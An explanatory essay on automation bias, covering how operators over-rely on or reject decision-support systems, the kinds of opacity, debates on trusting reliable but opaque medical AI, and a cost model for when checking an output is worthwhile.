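# Automation bias and operator knowledge: how people fail with algorithmic systems they do not understand

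## Operators, algorithms and the errors in question

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its reliability warrants, instead of checking other evidence. Psychologists working on aviation named it in the 1990s, and researchers have since studied it in hospitals, cars and air defence units, and among chatbot users.

A hospital pharmacist with twenty years' experience uses a program that recommends a dose for each prescription based on the patient's weight. The program is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends, ranks or flags while a person formally decides. The pharmacist is its operator, the person who uses, supervises or acts on its output. One morning the program recommends 550 milligrams, and the pharmacist approves it. The dose is wrong because a clerk typed the patient's weight into the admission form in pounds (110), and the program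 treats every figure in that field as kilograms. The ward chart, two clicks away, has the correct weight of 50 kilograms, which would give a dose of 250 milligrams.

Acting on a wrong output in this way is a commission error. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, give a real and much larger example: the UK Post Office's faulty accounting system, which contributed to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People accepted the system's figures even though the figures implied that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft. (No AI was involved, and one researcher whom they quote puts the scandal down to management rather than technology, so the bias is at most part of that story.)

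In the afternoon the pharmacist approves penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it. A nurse had recorded the allergy in a free-text note, which the program does not search, and the pharmacist took the absence of a warning to mean there was no problem. This is an omission error, a failure to act because the system gave no warning. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes another, in which the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground.

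The pharmacist opened the ward chart for every prescription in the first month but had almost stopped by the sixth. Complacency means checking less often than the system's error rate and the stakes warrant. The pharmacist was complacent by this definition, because the verification cost (the time and effort needed to find out whether an output is right) was only two clicks and an error meant a double dose. If the program made only one trivial error in a million prescriptions, it would be sensible to check rarely, and an error that got through would be bad luck. One accepted mistake therefore doesn't establish automation bias. Accident reports contain many wrong outputs that somebody accepted, but they rarely include how many right outputs the same person accepted for good reason.

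A colleague who hears about the overdose stops using the program, works out doses by hand, and makes more mistakes than the program did. This is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. Appropriate reliance means following the program when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition that requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. An operator can do one without the other, for instance by suspecting a dose is wrong but approving it anyway because the ward is waiting.

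### Four outcomes and one misleading total

Advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow or reject it. The four possible outcomes are following right advice, following wrong advice (over-reliance), rejecting right advice (under-reliance) and rejecting wrong advice. Overall accuracy combines the two good outcomes. If the system is usually right, an operator can follow most of its wrong advice and still be fairly accurate overall.

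Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA on several years of work, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each made 100 decisions while flying a simple simulated aircraft. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The aid gave a correct directive on 88 events, a wrong one on 6, and none on the other 6. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate. The table gives the average number of events per person, and some cells were calculated by subtraction.

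| What the aid did | Events | Right, with the aid | Wrong, with the aid | Right, without an aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right directive | 88 | 83.03 (right advice followed) | 4.97 (right advice not followed) | 71.85 |
| Wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 (wrong advice rejected) | 3.92 (wrong advice followed: commission errors) | about 6 |
| No directive | 6 | 3.56 (event noticed) | 2.44 (event missed: omission errors) | 5.82 |
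| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 11.33 | 83.68 |

In the bottom row, the students with the aid scored five points higher. But a person who pressed whatever button the aid named and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88, and the aided students averaged 88.67. A supervisor who saw only the total could not have distinguished them from someone who had stopped monitoring. They made errors slightly more than half the time on the twelve events where they had to check the gauges themselves.

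The comparison with the unaided students is clearest for omissions. On the same six events, without any prompts, the unaided students missed an average of 0.18, while those with the aid missed 2.44. The "about 6" in the row above seems to be a product of the scoring, because nobody can follow a wrong directive they never received. These results don't justify removing the aid. With it, people handled about eleven more ordinary events correctly and about six fewer unusual ones, which is a net benefit if all events matter equally but not if the unusual ones are engine fires.

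The four outcomes have a weakness of their own, which is that they leave out what the operator would have done alone. Had the pharmacist misread the admission form too, the overdose would have gone through without any program. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this point about much of the research: agreeing with an output is not the same as relying on it. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer, show the advice, and ask again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results by who was right to begin with. If the person was right and the advice wrong, holding firm is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. If the person was wrong and the advice right, switching is correct AI reliance and holding firm is incorrect self-reliance. Two rates follow:

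- relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)
- relative AI-reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

A person with perfectly appropriate reliance scores 1 on both. Someone who always switches scores 0 and 1.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a similarly strict measure from an earlier review that counts only cases where a wrong output displaced an initially correct judgement. This isolates the bias well, but it would exclude the pharmacist's error, because the pharmacist never formed a first judgement about the dose. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice also probably makes them think harder than they would at work. Rates from such experiments may therefore understate the rate on an ordinary ward.

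Studies also define over-reliance differently, which makes comparing them risky. Some researchers count every acceptance of wrong advice, while others count only cases where the person was initially right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) uses the narrower definition for teams that answered questions with help from two AI systems. The teams were misled on 1.7% of the occasions when they were initially correct, and missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped. Under-reliance was therefore the more frequent error, at least in a question-answering task.

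Those figures also complicate the common view that algorithm aversion and automation bias are opposite ends of one spectrum. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human–AI collaboration, takes this view, and it has some support, since the strong teams in the question-answering study leaned towards under-reliance and the weak ones towards over-reliance. But one person can make both errors in a single shift, trusting the program on doses it gets wrong and ignoring it on interactions it gets right. Changing how much that person trusts the program overall would reduce one error but increase the other, because the person can't tell when the program is right.

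### Knowledge of the task, of the system and of AI

The pharmacist in the invented case has domain knowledge, or skill in the task itself, from twenty years of practice, and would have queried a dose of 550 milligrams in a junior colleague's handwriting. The pharmacist lacks system knowledge, which is what an operator knows about a particular system's purpose, inputs, rules, error rates and limits. The pharmacist doesn't know that the weight comes from the admission form, that the program doesn't check units, or that it skips free-text notes. An operator's mental model is their set of working beliefs about what the system does, when it acts and where it fails. In the pharmacist's mental model, the program reads the whole record.

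General AI knowledge is knowledge of AI as a technology, apart from any particular system. The pharmacist may have plenty of it from a training day on machine learning, but it would not have revealed the problem with the pounds. The technician who installed the program knows which fields it reads but may not know what a dangerous dose looks like. A machine-learning researcher visiting the ward might not know either of these things.

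In practice people often have one kind without the others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, warns that the average officer may lack the AI training needed to understand the technology's risks at a technical level, however much that officer knows about war. Kahn and colleagues describe drivers who learn what their cars' assistance features do as they go along, sometimes from written notes accompanying over-the-air software updates, with no exam or certificate. An update may change the car's behaviour and leave the driver's knowledge of the system out of date, even though they know the roads as well as ever.

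The phrase "AI literacy" tends to blur these distinctions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, define it roughly as the competency to use AI tools effectively and beneficially. On that definition a hospital could teach AI literacy to its entire staff and leave every one of them unaware of the unit problem. One sentence in a manual would have dealt with it. (Opacity, the condition of a system whose route from input to output some people or all people cannot follow, is a separate obstacle, and the dosing program need not have it.)

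Lack of knowledge also does not fully explain the errors, since an operator can know how often a system fails without knowing that it is failing now. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot himself. In an email quoted by Kahn and colleagues, he wrote that he had got so comfortable that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls. He presumably knew more about the product than almost any customer. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that the aid could fail, and if anything they underestimated it, guessing that it gave correct directives about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still followed about two thirds of the wrong ones.

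### From process plants to chatbots

The concern behind automation bias is older than the term. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with process plants and takes some examples from flight decks, argued that a designer who regards operators as unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible, leaving them to monitor the machine and do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Vigilance studies had already found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, since people can copy down readings without taking them in.

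The operator's ability to step in also declines. Physical skills fade without practice, and Bainbridge thought that people develop useful knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and getting feedback. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. A clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite fits her view, though it is only one study and concerns a very different kind of work. Three months after AI support was introduced, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by 6%.

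Bainbridge's most serious irony is that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable, even though the organisation automated those decisions because it considered human judgement inadequate. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. She concluded that where operators must follow the details, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if other methods would be technically more efficient. She added that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

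This argument drew on earlier studies and industrial practice, not a new experiment, and it applies best to operators who have no independent way to check. By contrast, the pharmacist had the ward chart, and Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen as the faulty aid. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996 for failures like these, in which people don't use better evidence that is available, or see it and discount it. The distinction matters for remedies because reminding people to check doesn't help when they have no way to do so.

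In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, which includes lapses of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers set an alarm to miss as few dangerous conditions as possible but forget how rare those conditions are, so most of the alarms are false. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. This makes the operator's role a by-product of the automation and encourages misuse and disuse. Blaming only the pharmacist's carelessness would overlook whoever decided that the program needed no check on units.

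Lee and See later distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Surveys of users still tend to miss this distinction. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because workload, time and self-confidence also affect it. A pharmacist with forty prescriptions waiting may distrust the program and still approve its doses, so low trust on a questionnaire is weak evidence that anybody is checking.

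Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with current tools, and that evidence of it in tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since their previous report in January 2025. Some of that evidence fits the concept only loosely. In one study they cite, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions towards those the chatbot suggested. This influence may be worrying, but it is hard to place among the four outcomes because there is no correct answer to check an opinion against. A randomised experiment with 2,784 participants is closer to the pharmacist's situation. Participants did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system, some of which were wrong. They were less likely to correct the wrong ones when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Bengio and colleagues also note that the size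 and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so a rate measured in one workplace is a poor guide to the rate in another.

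## Two reasons for not knowing: opaque systems and uninformed operators

The pharmacist approved a double dose without knowing that the dosing program ignores units, which its programmer could have explained in one sentence. A pathologist might use a neural network to count plasma cells in bone marrow, where too many can indicate the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The network learns from labelled examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights. The pathologist doesn't know why it labelled one cell a plasma cell but not the next, and the engineers who built it may not know either. People call both systems black boxes, but asking the developers would have given the pharmacist the missing information and would do little to help the pathologist. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" can refer either to a property of a system or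 to the situation of the person using it.

### Opaque to whom?

Jenna Burrell's influential 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'* separated three forms of opacity. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) lists them as secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the character and scale of machine learning. A lender that refuses to publish its credit-scoring formula is opaque through secrecy. If it publishes the formula as computer code, technical illiteracy still prevents most applicants from understanding it. If it replaces the formula with a network of a million weights, its own engineers may be unable to follow how an application leads to a score. Burrell attributes this last difficulty to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and human-scale reasoning.

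The pharmacist's case doesn't fit any of these very well. The hospital never passed on the list of fields that the program uses. Nobody hid the list or needed to read code to understand it, and the program is simple. This may well be the most ordinary reason operators don't know how a system works, and it is easy to overlook because it requires neither bad motives nor complicated technology.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives definitions that do cover the pharmacist. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, the parts that bear on whether its result is justified). It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being the person is. The dosing program was opaque to the pharmacist on the morning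 of the overdose, but not essentially opaque, because the pharmacist could have learned the missing elements within hours. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings, because no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand such fast and complex computations.

The word "all" makes these definitions easy to satisfy. A system counts as essentially opaque if one relevant element is impossible for the operator to know, even if the operator could learn all the others. Humphreys says partial and full opacity could also be defined, but leaves that to the reader. He adds that relevance varies, since one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to include. The missing check on units is relevant to the pharmacist, but the routine that sorts patients alphabetically isn't.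 Operators of an essentially opaque system may therefore still be able to learn what matters to their work.

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and untrained users and asks what a skilled person could hope to know about a complex system. She identifies three kinds of knowledge: which algorithm the system follows, how the code carries it out, and what happened when the code ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. The dosing program's algorithm multiplies the weight in kilograms by 5 milligrams, and its code does this correctly. The overdose happened because, in one particular run, a weight of 110 pounds was entered as 110 kilograms. A pharmacist who knew the formula would still have approved the dose unless the screen also showed the weight the program had used.

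Creel argues that knowing one of these things does not guarantee knowing another, and her examples support this. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew what two standard software packages were meant to compute. When they ran the same model through both, they discovered coding errors that their field had not noticed. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, which reading the code would not reveal. An engineer can print every weight in a neural network and trace every step for one image, and still be unable to say what rule the network has learned or how much each part contributed to the answer.

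Creel argues that slowing a computation down until a human could examine each step, as Humphreys had suggested, might not make it transparent. For a long program, the examination could take longer than the examiner's lifetime, and even a complete trace might not show how the steps combine to produce the result. Operators face the same problem in practice, since a printout of the weights would be full disclosure in one sense but useless to the pathologist.

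### Who can explain the system, and who has the facts

The pharmacist's case differs from the pathologist's in whether anyone can explain the system and whether the operator has the facts that someone else already has. The table combines these two questions.

| | The operator has the available facts | The operator lacks the available facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody can explain the system** | A pharmacist knows the dosing rule, where the weight comes from, and that nothing checks the unit. | A pharmacist with the same program believes that it reads the whole record. |
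| **Nobody can fully explain the system** | A pathologist can't say why the network labelled a cell, but knows which kinds of cell it often gets wrong. | A pathologist with the same network knows only that it is "94% accurate". |

The top right cell includes pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose manuals did not describe the software that could push the aircraft's nose down. It also includes people who relied on the Post Office's accounting system without hearing of its known faults. The bottom right cell probably includes caseworkers in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, who saw a risk score without the reasons for it.

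An operator in the bottom right cell is using an opaque system and has not been told what is known about it. The system's opacity tends to hide the operator's lack of information. A vendor can truthfully tell a hospital that nobody fully understands a neural network, and the hospital may wrongly conclude that there is nothing to tell the pathologists. Informing operators may take only a page of documentation, whereas making the system transparent may mean replacing it.

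Which row a system belongs in depends on what the operator asks. Perhaps nobody can explain why the network called a particular cell a plasma cell. But the vendor can find out how often it misses plasma cells with an unusual shape by testing it on a few hundred of them and counting the misses. The vendor may never have run that test. In that case the pathologist lacks the answer because nobody has measured it, even though it is neither secret nor beyond human understanding.

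### Finding the cause from the remedy

The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* draws on Burrell to argue that policy should depend on what causes the opacity in each case. Conversely, finding out which remedy would work identifies the cause.

To find out why an operator didn't know enough to reject a wrong output, an investigator can ask the system's builders the question whose answer would have prevented the mistake. For the overdose, that question is what the program does with a weight in pounds, and the builders know the answer. If the pharmacist, once told, can predict what will happen when a clerk types 110, the weight in pounds, for a patient who weighs 50 kilograms, the cause was a lack of disclosure.

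Sometimes operators have information about a system but can't interpret it. A vendor might state in a manual that its network has a sensitivity of 0.6 for plasmablastic cells (an abnormal form of plasma cell). An operator who doesn't know that sensitivity is the share of such cells that the network finds won't understand this figure without training, even if the vendor sends the manual again.

If the builders can't answer either, someone can try a simpler model, such as a short list of rules or a points score, on the same cases. If it does about as well as the network, the opacity was a design choice that the hospital need not accept. If it makes many more mistakes, the hospital has to decide whether being able to follow the model is worth the extra errors. A hospital that keeps the network can then only measure how reliable it is, and on which cases.

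Burrell's proposals, as Durán and Jongsma report them, are similarly mixed, and no single one would help everyone in the table. She suggests regulation and audits, more transparent alternatives such as open-source software, education for the public and for programmers, and simpler models that leave out features that don't affect the classification.

The test has weaknesses. Causes can overlap. If a company keeps secret a network that its own engineers can't understand, for example, disclosure will solve only part of the problem. Errors may also continue after disclosure, because an operator can have the relevant fact and, like Skitka's students, not act on it. The pharmacist's prediction is therefore a better measure of whether disclosure worked than the pharmacist's next hundred approvals, since a pharmacist who predicts correctly may still approve the wrong dose for reasons other than ignorance.

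### Is proven reliability enough?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, and its mechanism remains uncertain. Defenders of opaque systems in medicine take this history as evidence that a treatment or diagnosis can deserve trust before anyone can explain it. They add that plausible explanations have led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but a series of clinical trials showed they were wrong. An experienced clinician's judgement is often hard to inspect as well. If a hospital rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic systems because staff can't understand how it works, they will miss some diseases that it would have detected.

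The mastectomy case is the best part of this argument, because it shows a good explanation failing where a trial succeeded. But the argument's defenders draw a narrow conclusion from it. They want hospitals to use a system only for the exact task on which someone has tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Drugs also come with a leaflet that lists the doses, the side effects and the patients who shouldn't take them, and the history of aspirin doesn't suggest that doctors can do without this information.

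Durán and Jongsma give the position a more formal basis, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view medical staff are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Staff can't follow its workings, but they may trust a dose because the system is reliable. They draw their evidence of reliability from four sources:

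- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which examines whether a result reflects the core of the model or an accident of how someone built it
- the record of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- the judgement of experts

They also attack the main alternative, in which a second program displays the variables that supposedly drove the first program's output. They argue that the user then needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* answers that even an approximate explanation can improve users' working understanding of a system, but only experiments on users can settle that claim. Durán and Jongsma are also not quite consistent about transparency. They reject it as a requirement but elsewhere call it necessary,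 though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, as Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*.

Their formal definition is weaker than the word "reliable" suggests. It requires only that a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process that has so far been right by luck. It sets no minimum, so a system that was right 60% of the time could meet it. Whether such a system deserves trust therefore depends on the evidence from the four sources and the cases it came from.

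#### The average and the case at hand

Operators deal with individual cases, never the average one. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of plasma cells, which may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells in a sample when a doctor first examines it. The World Health Organization's 2022 criteria set the threshold for myeloma at 10%, which falls within that range.

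Some arithmetic shows how much an average can hide. Imagine a sample of 1,000 cells, of which 100 are plasma cells, and a network that is 94% accurate on it. The network makes 60 mistakes. If they are spread evenly, it misses 6 of the plasma cells. If all 60 are missed plasma cells, it finds only 40, reports a share of 4% where the truth is 10%, and puts a patient who meets the threshold well below it. The accuracy is 94% either way. (A program that never labelled anything a plasma cell would score 90%.)

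Gitau adds that a model might do well on typical plasma cells and fail on plasmablastic ones, which are most common in high-grade disease. This example is hypothetical, not a measurement of any particular product, but it shows how an average can hide failures and why the pathologist in the bottom right cell of the table can't do much with "94% accurate".

A confidence figure for each cell would partly meet the objection. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma accept a critic's suggestion that measures of uncertainty could count as further evidence of reliability. Such figures help if they are well calibrated, so that, for example, the network is right on about 70% of the cells to which it assigns 70% confidence. But Gitau notes that modern deep networks tend to be overconfident. Even a well-calibrated figure is an average over all the cells with the same score, and these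 may include a kind of cell that the network nearly always gets wrong.

#### When conditions change

An algorithm that is reliable at one time and place may also become unreliable when conditions change. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that rates the severity of cancers and has learned, correctly, that patients from one postal district are at higher risk because of a toxic factory there. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk is gone, but the unchanged algorithm still rates doubtful scans from that district as serious. Doctors may not notice, because a surgeon who removes a tumour that would never have caused trouble doesn't find out that the operation was unnecessary. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised controlled trials could expose such overtreatment. Whether or not that is true, the example weakens one of the four sources of evidence, because the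 hospital's record would look like a long run of successes.

The same thing could happen to the dosing program if the hospital took over a clinic whose scales show pounds. The program's error rate would rise immediately, though its code had not changed. Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin is a poor comparison here because its mechanism stays constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new information.

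Durán and Jongsma concede much of this. They say that IBM's Watson for Oncology differed in reliability between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. They also hold that trusting a result doesn't settle what to do about it. Suppose an algorithm reliably predicts that a premature baby is at raised risk of sepsis. One doctor may give antibiotics at once, another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both can say they are putting safety first. In their response to critics, they ask that physicians at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality. The pharmacist would have met neither requirement, although the program was simple and somebody could have explained it completely.

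The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. In a review of the arguments for and against requiring explanations, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. That seems right, because hospitals and pathologists make different decisions. A hospital choosing between systems needs to know how each performs across its patients, and average reliability on similar patients is good evidence for that. But the same evidence may not help a pathologist decide whether to accept one count, because that depends on whether the sample is of a kind on which the network fails.

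### What an operator can still learn about an opaque system

An operator can know what a neural network is for without understanding its weights. One network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The forecast was correct because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A doctor who took the score as a measure of who needed care would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The doctor needed to be told only that the score predicts death given the usual treatment. *AI Fails* (Rotner, Hodge and Danley, 2020), a report from the research organisation MITRE, recommends that developers write down the uses they did and did not intend, the trade-offs they made and the risks they found.

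The training data can also be described, including who labelled them. Experienced haematologists disagree about borderline plasma cells. Gitau observes that a model trained on one person's labels learns that person's version of the standard, and that a majority vote among several people erases their disagreement. If a pathologist knows that every label came from one laboratory and classifies a borderline cell differently from the network, they can treat this as a possible difference of convention. Without that knowledge, they may take the network's answer as a fact about the cell.

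A performance figure should come with a description of the population and test conditions. If the vendor tested the network on adults at one hospital, with one make of slide scanner, then a pathologist with samples from children or a different scanner has no figure that applies to them. That pathologist should check the network's output more, at least until someone has run a local test.

Error rates by type of case would help the pathologist most, but they take the most work to produce, especially for rare types. Suppose the test set contains ten plasmablastic cells and the network gets all ten right. A network that was wrong about 26% of such cells would still get all ten right about one time in twenty, so a perfect score on ten cells doesn't rule out a high error rate. Someone also has to check what the system passed over. Creel describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who were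 considering deep learning to help choose which particle collisions to keep, about 100 of the 600 million detected each second. Unless they set aside a sample of the rejects, they couldn't tell how many interesting collisions the network had discarded.

Even a good table of error rates helps only an operator who can tell which row the current case belongs in. A warning about plasmablastic cells, for example, helps a pathologist who can recognise them but not an administrator. Knowing a system's error rates therefore adds to domain knowledge but can't replace it.

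All of these facts go out of date. Rotner and colleagues stress that developers update data and model versions all the time, so an error rate without a date and a version number may describe a system that the hospital no longer uses. The vendor will know when it has released a new version, but it probably won't know that the hospital has bought a new scanner, taken over a clinic or changed its admission form. Operators may keep trusting a figure from before the change unless somebody at the hospital has the job of telling them about it.

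## Why people stop checking

The pharmacist stopped opening the ward chart without ever deciding to, and probably did so gradually. At first the pharmacist expected a new program to make mistakes, and looked for them. After a few hundred charts had matched its output, opening another seemed less useful. Meanwhile, phone calls and nurses at the hatch were more pressing than a dose that looked plausible. Checking took only two clicks and a few seconds of reading, but the pharmacist had to do it every time, and skipping it had no visible consequence.

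Past success can mislead people because they learn about a system's errors mostly by checking. Suppose a program is wrong on 2% of prescriptions and a check catches 80% of its errors. A pharmacist who checks the first 50 prescriptions has about a 45% chance of finding no errors. A pharmacist who then stops checking will probably miss the later errors that would have corrected this good impression.

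Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain complacency and automation bias largely by attention. People have limited attention, and the tasks they must do by hand compete with watching the machine. The more they trust the machine, the more attention they give to everything else. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, quote Parasuraman and Manzey as calling these responses "conscious or unconscious", so a pharmacist who has stopped checking may sincerely believe they still check. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that the bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action instead of helping with the analysis, and when it doesn't show how confident it is in each case. The dosing program has both features. It names one dose, and a dose based on a wrong weight looks the same on the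 screen as any other.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking less is not always a mistake. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes models in which reliance depends on how likely people think the system is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. A simple rule for checking uses similar quantities. A check is worthwhile when

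p × c × L > v

where p is the probability that the output is wrong, c is the chance that a check would catch the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and v is the verification cost, in the same units as the loss.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 20 contain errors. Each uncaught error costs 500, each check costs 10, and a check catches 80% of errors. Ten of the 20 errors are in 50 cases of a kind known to be hard for the system.

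| Policy | Cost of checks | Errors caught, on average | Loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check all 1,000 cases | 10,000 | 16 | 8,000 | −2,000 |
| Check 50 cases at random | 500 | 0.8 | 400 | −100 |
| Check the 50 hard cases | 500 | 8 | 4,000 | 3,500 |

A check breaks even when the probability of error is 10 ÷ (0.8 × 500), or 2.5%. The average case has a 2% chance of being wrong, so an operator who can't tell one case from another does best by checking nothing. But the hard cases have a 20% chance of being wrong, and the remaining 950 only about 1%. An operator who knows the system well enough to identify the hard cases gains 3,500 by checking only those, with the same program, skill and cost per check. For the pharmacist, the hard cases might be the prescriptions for which a clerk typed in the weight by hand.

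Domain knowledge affects a different part of the rule, the chance of catching an error, because people gain little from checking if they can't recognise a wrong answer. General AI knowledge may convince an operator that the probability of error is above zero, but it doesn't help them identify the 50 cases.

The best policy in the table still lets 12 of the 20 errors through. That may be tolerable if an error means a reprinted label, but not if it means a death. If each error cost 5,000 instead of 500, the break-even probability would fall to 0.25%, and checking every case would gain 70,000. The rule also ignores two effects of checking. Checkers can turn a right output into a wrong one, which makes checks less valuable than they look, but checks also provide information about the error rate, which makes them more valuable. Fifty random checks lose 100 in the example, but a hospital might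 accept that loss to discover that a newly acquired clinic has been sending weights in pounds.

The person who does the check often doesn't bear the loss from an error. Suppose the pharmacist feels only a tenth of the harm, or 50. Then even a hard case isn't worth checking for the pharmacist, because the expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.8 × 50 = 8, less than the 10 it takes to check. The evidence is mixed on whether holding people accountable closes this gap. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation could lead them into errors. Imposing accountability made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern in a post hoc analysis, and it may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible.

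### Students who stopped watching the gauges

The best-known evidence that people stop checking comes from simulated flights in which students followed most of an aid's wrong directives. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) appears to report the same experiment as Skitka's NASA report. The 1999 paper's abstract states that people without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the events the aid failed to announce, but the aided group did better across all 100 events, according to the totals in the NASA report.

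Later accounts have made the error rates look worse. In *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, Qadir and Mumtaz (2026) give rates of 55% for omission errors and "approaching 100%" for commission errors. The rates in the NASA report average 41% for omission errors and 65% for commission errors. Fewer than a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong directives, and one followed none.

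The students' other results fit the attentional account only partly. If the aided students had moved attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have kept their symbol closer to the moving target than the unaided students did. But they were not significantly better at this, and they didn't find the experiment easier or report less effort. They evidently watched the gauges less, but it isn't clear what they did with the attention they saved.

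The students' questionnaire answers suggest that responsibility mattered. Those who felt that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. Students who thought the aid often gave wrong directives made fewer errors. Expecting mistakes may have kept them alert, or they may have noticed more of the aid's mistakes because they kept watching the gauges.

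In a follow-up, Skitka tested whether a second person would help. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors as the students flying alone. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, which made no difference either. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems. A second person with no other task might have caught more errors, but hospitals and flight decks rarely employ anyone only to monitor.

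### Not looking, and overriding what one has seen

The pharmacist who approved the overdose never opened the ward chart. Another pharmacist might have opened it, seen the weight of 50 kilograms, and approved 550 milligrams anyway, assuming the program had factored in something else. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first pharmacist's error weak automation bias, which means following a system's output, or its lack of a warning, without checking available evidence that contradicts it. Strong automation bias means following the system despite knowing about that evidence. They compare weak bias to negligence and describe strong bias as deference to a machine.

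Showing the charted weight next to the dose would probably have stopped the pharmacist who didn't look, but it wouldn't have helped the one who had already seen the weight. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly argue that the word "over-reliance" covers several different mechanisms, and that training, a popular response, doesn't address all of them.

It is harder to say which kind is more common. In a 1992 simulation by Mosier, Palmer and Degani, a checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that wasn't on fire. Three quarters of the pilots with an automated checklist shut it down, compared with a quarter of those with a traditional one. Jovchevski and colleagues say the pilots disregarded contradictory cockpit indicators. But the number of shutdowns doesn't show whether a pilot read the indicators and dismissed them or never looked at them.

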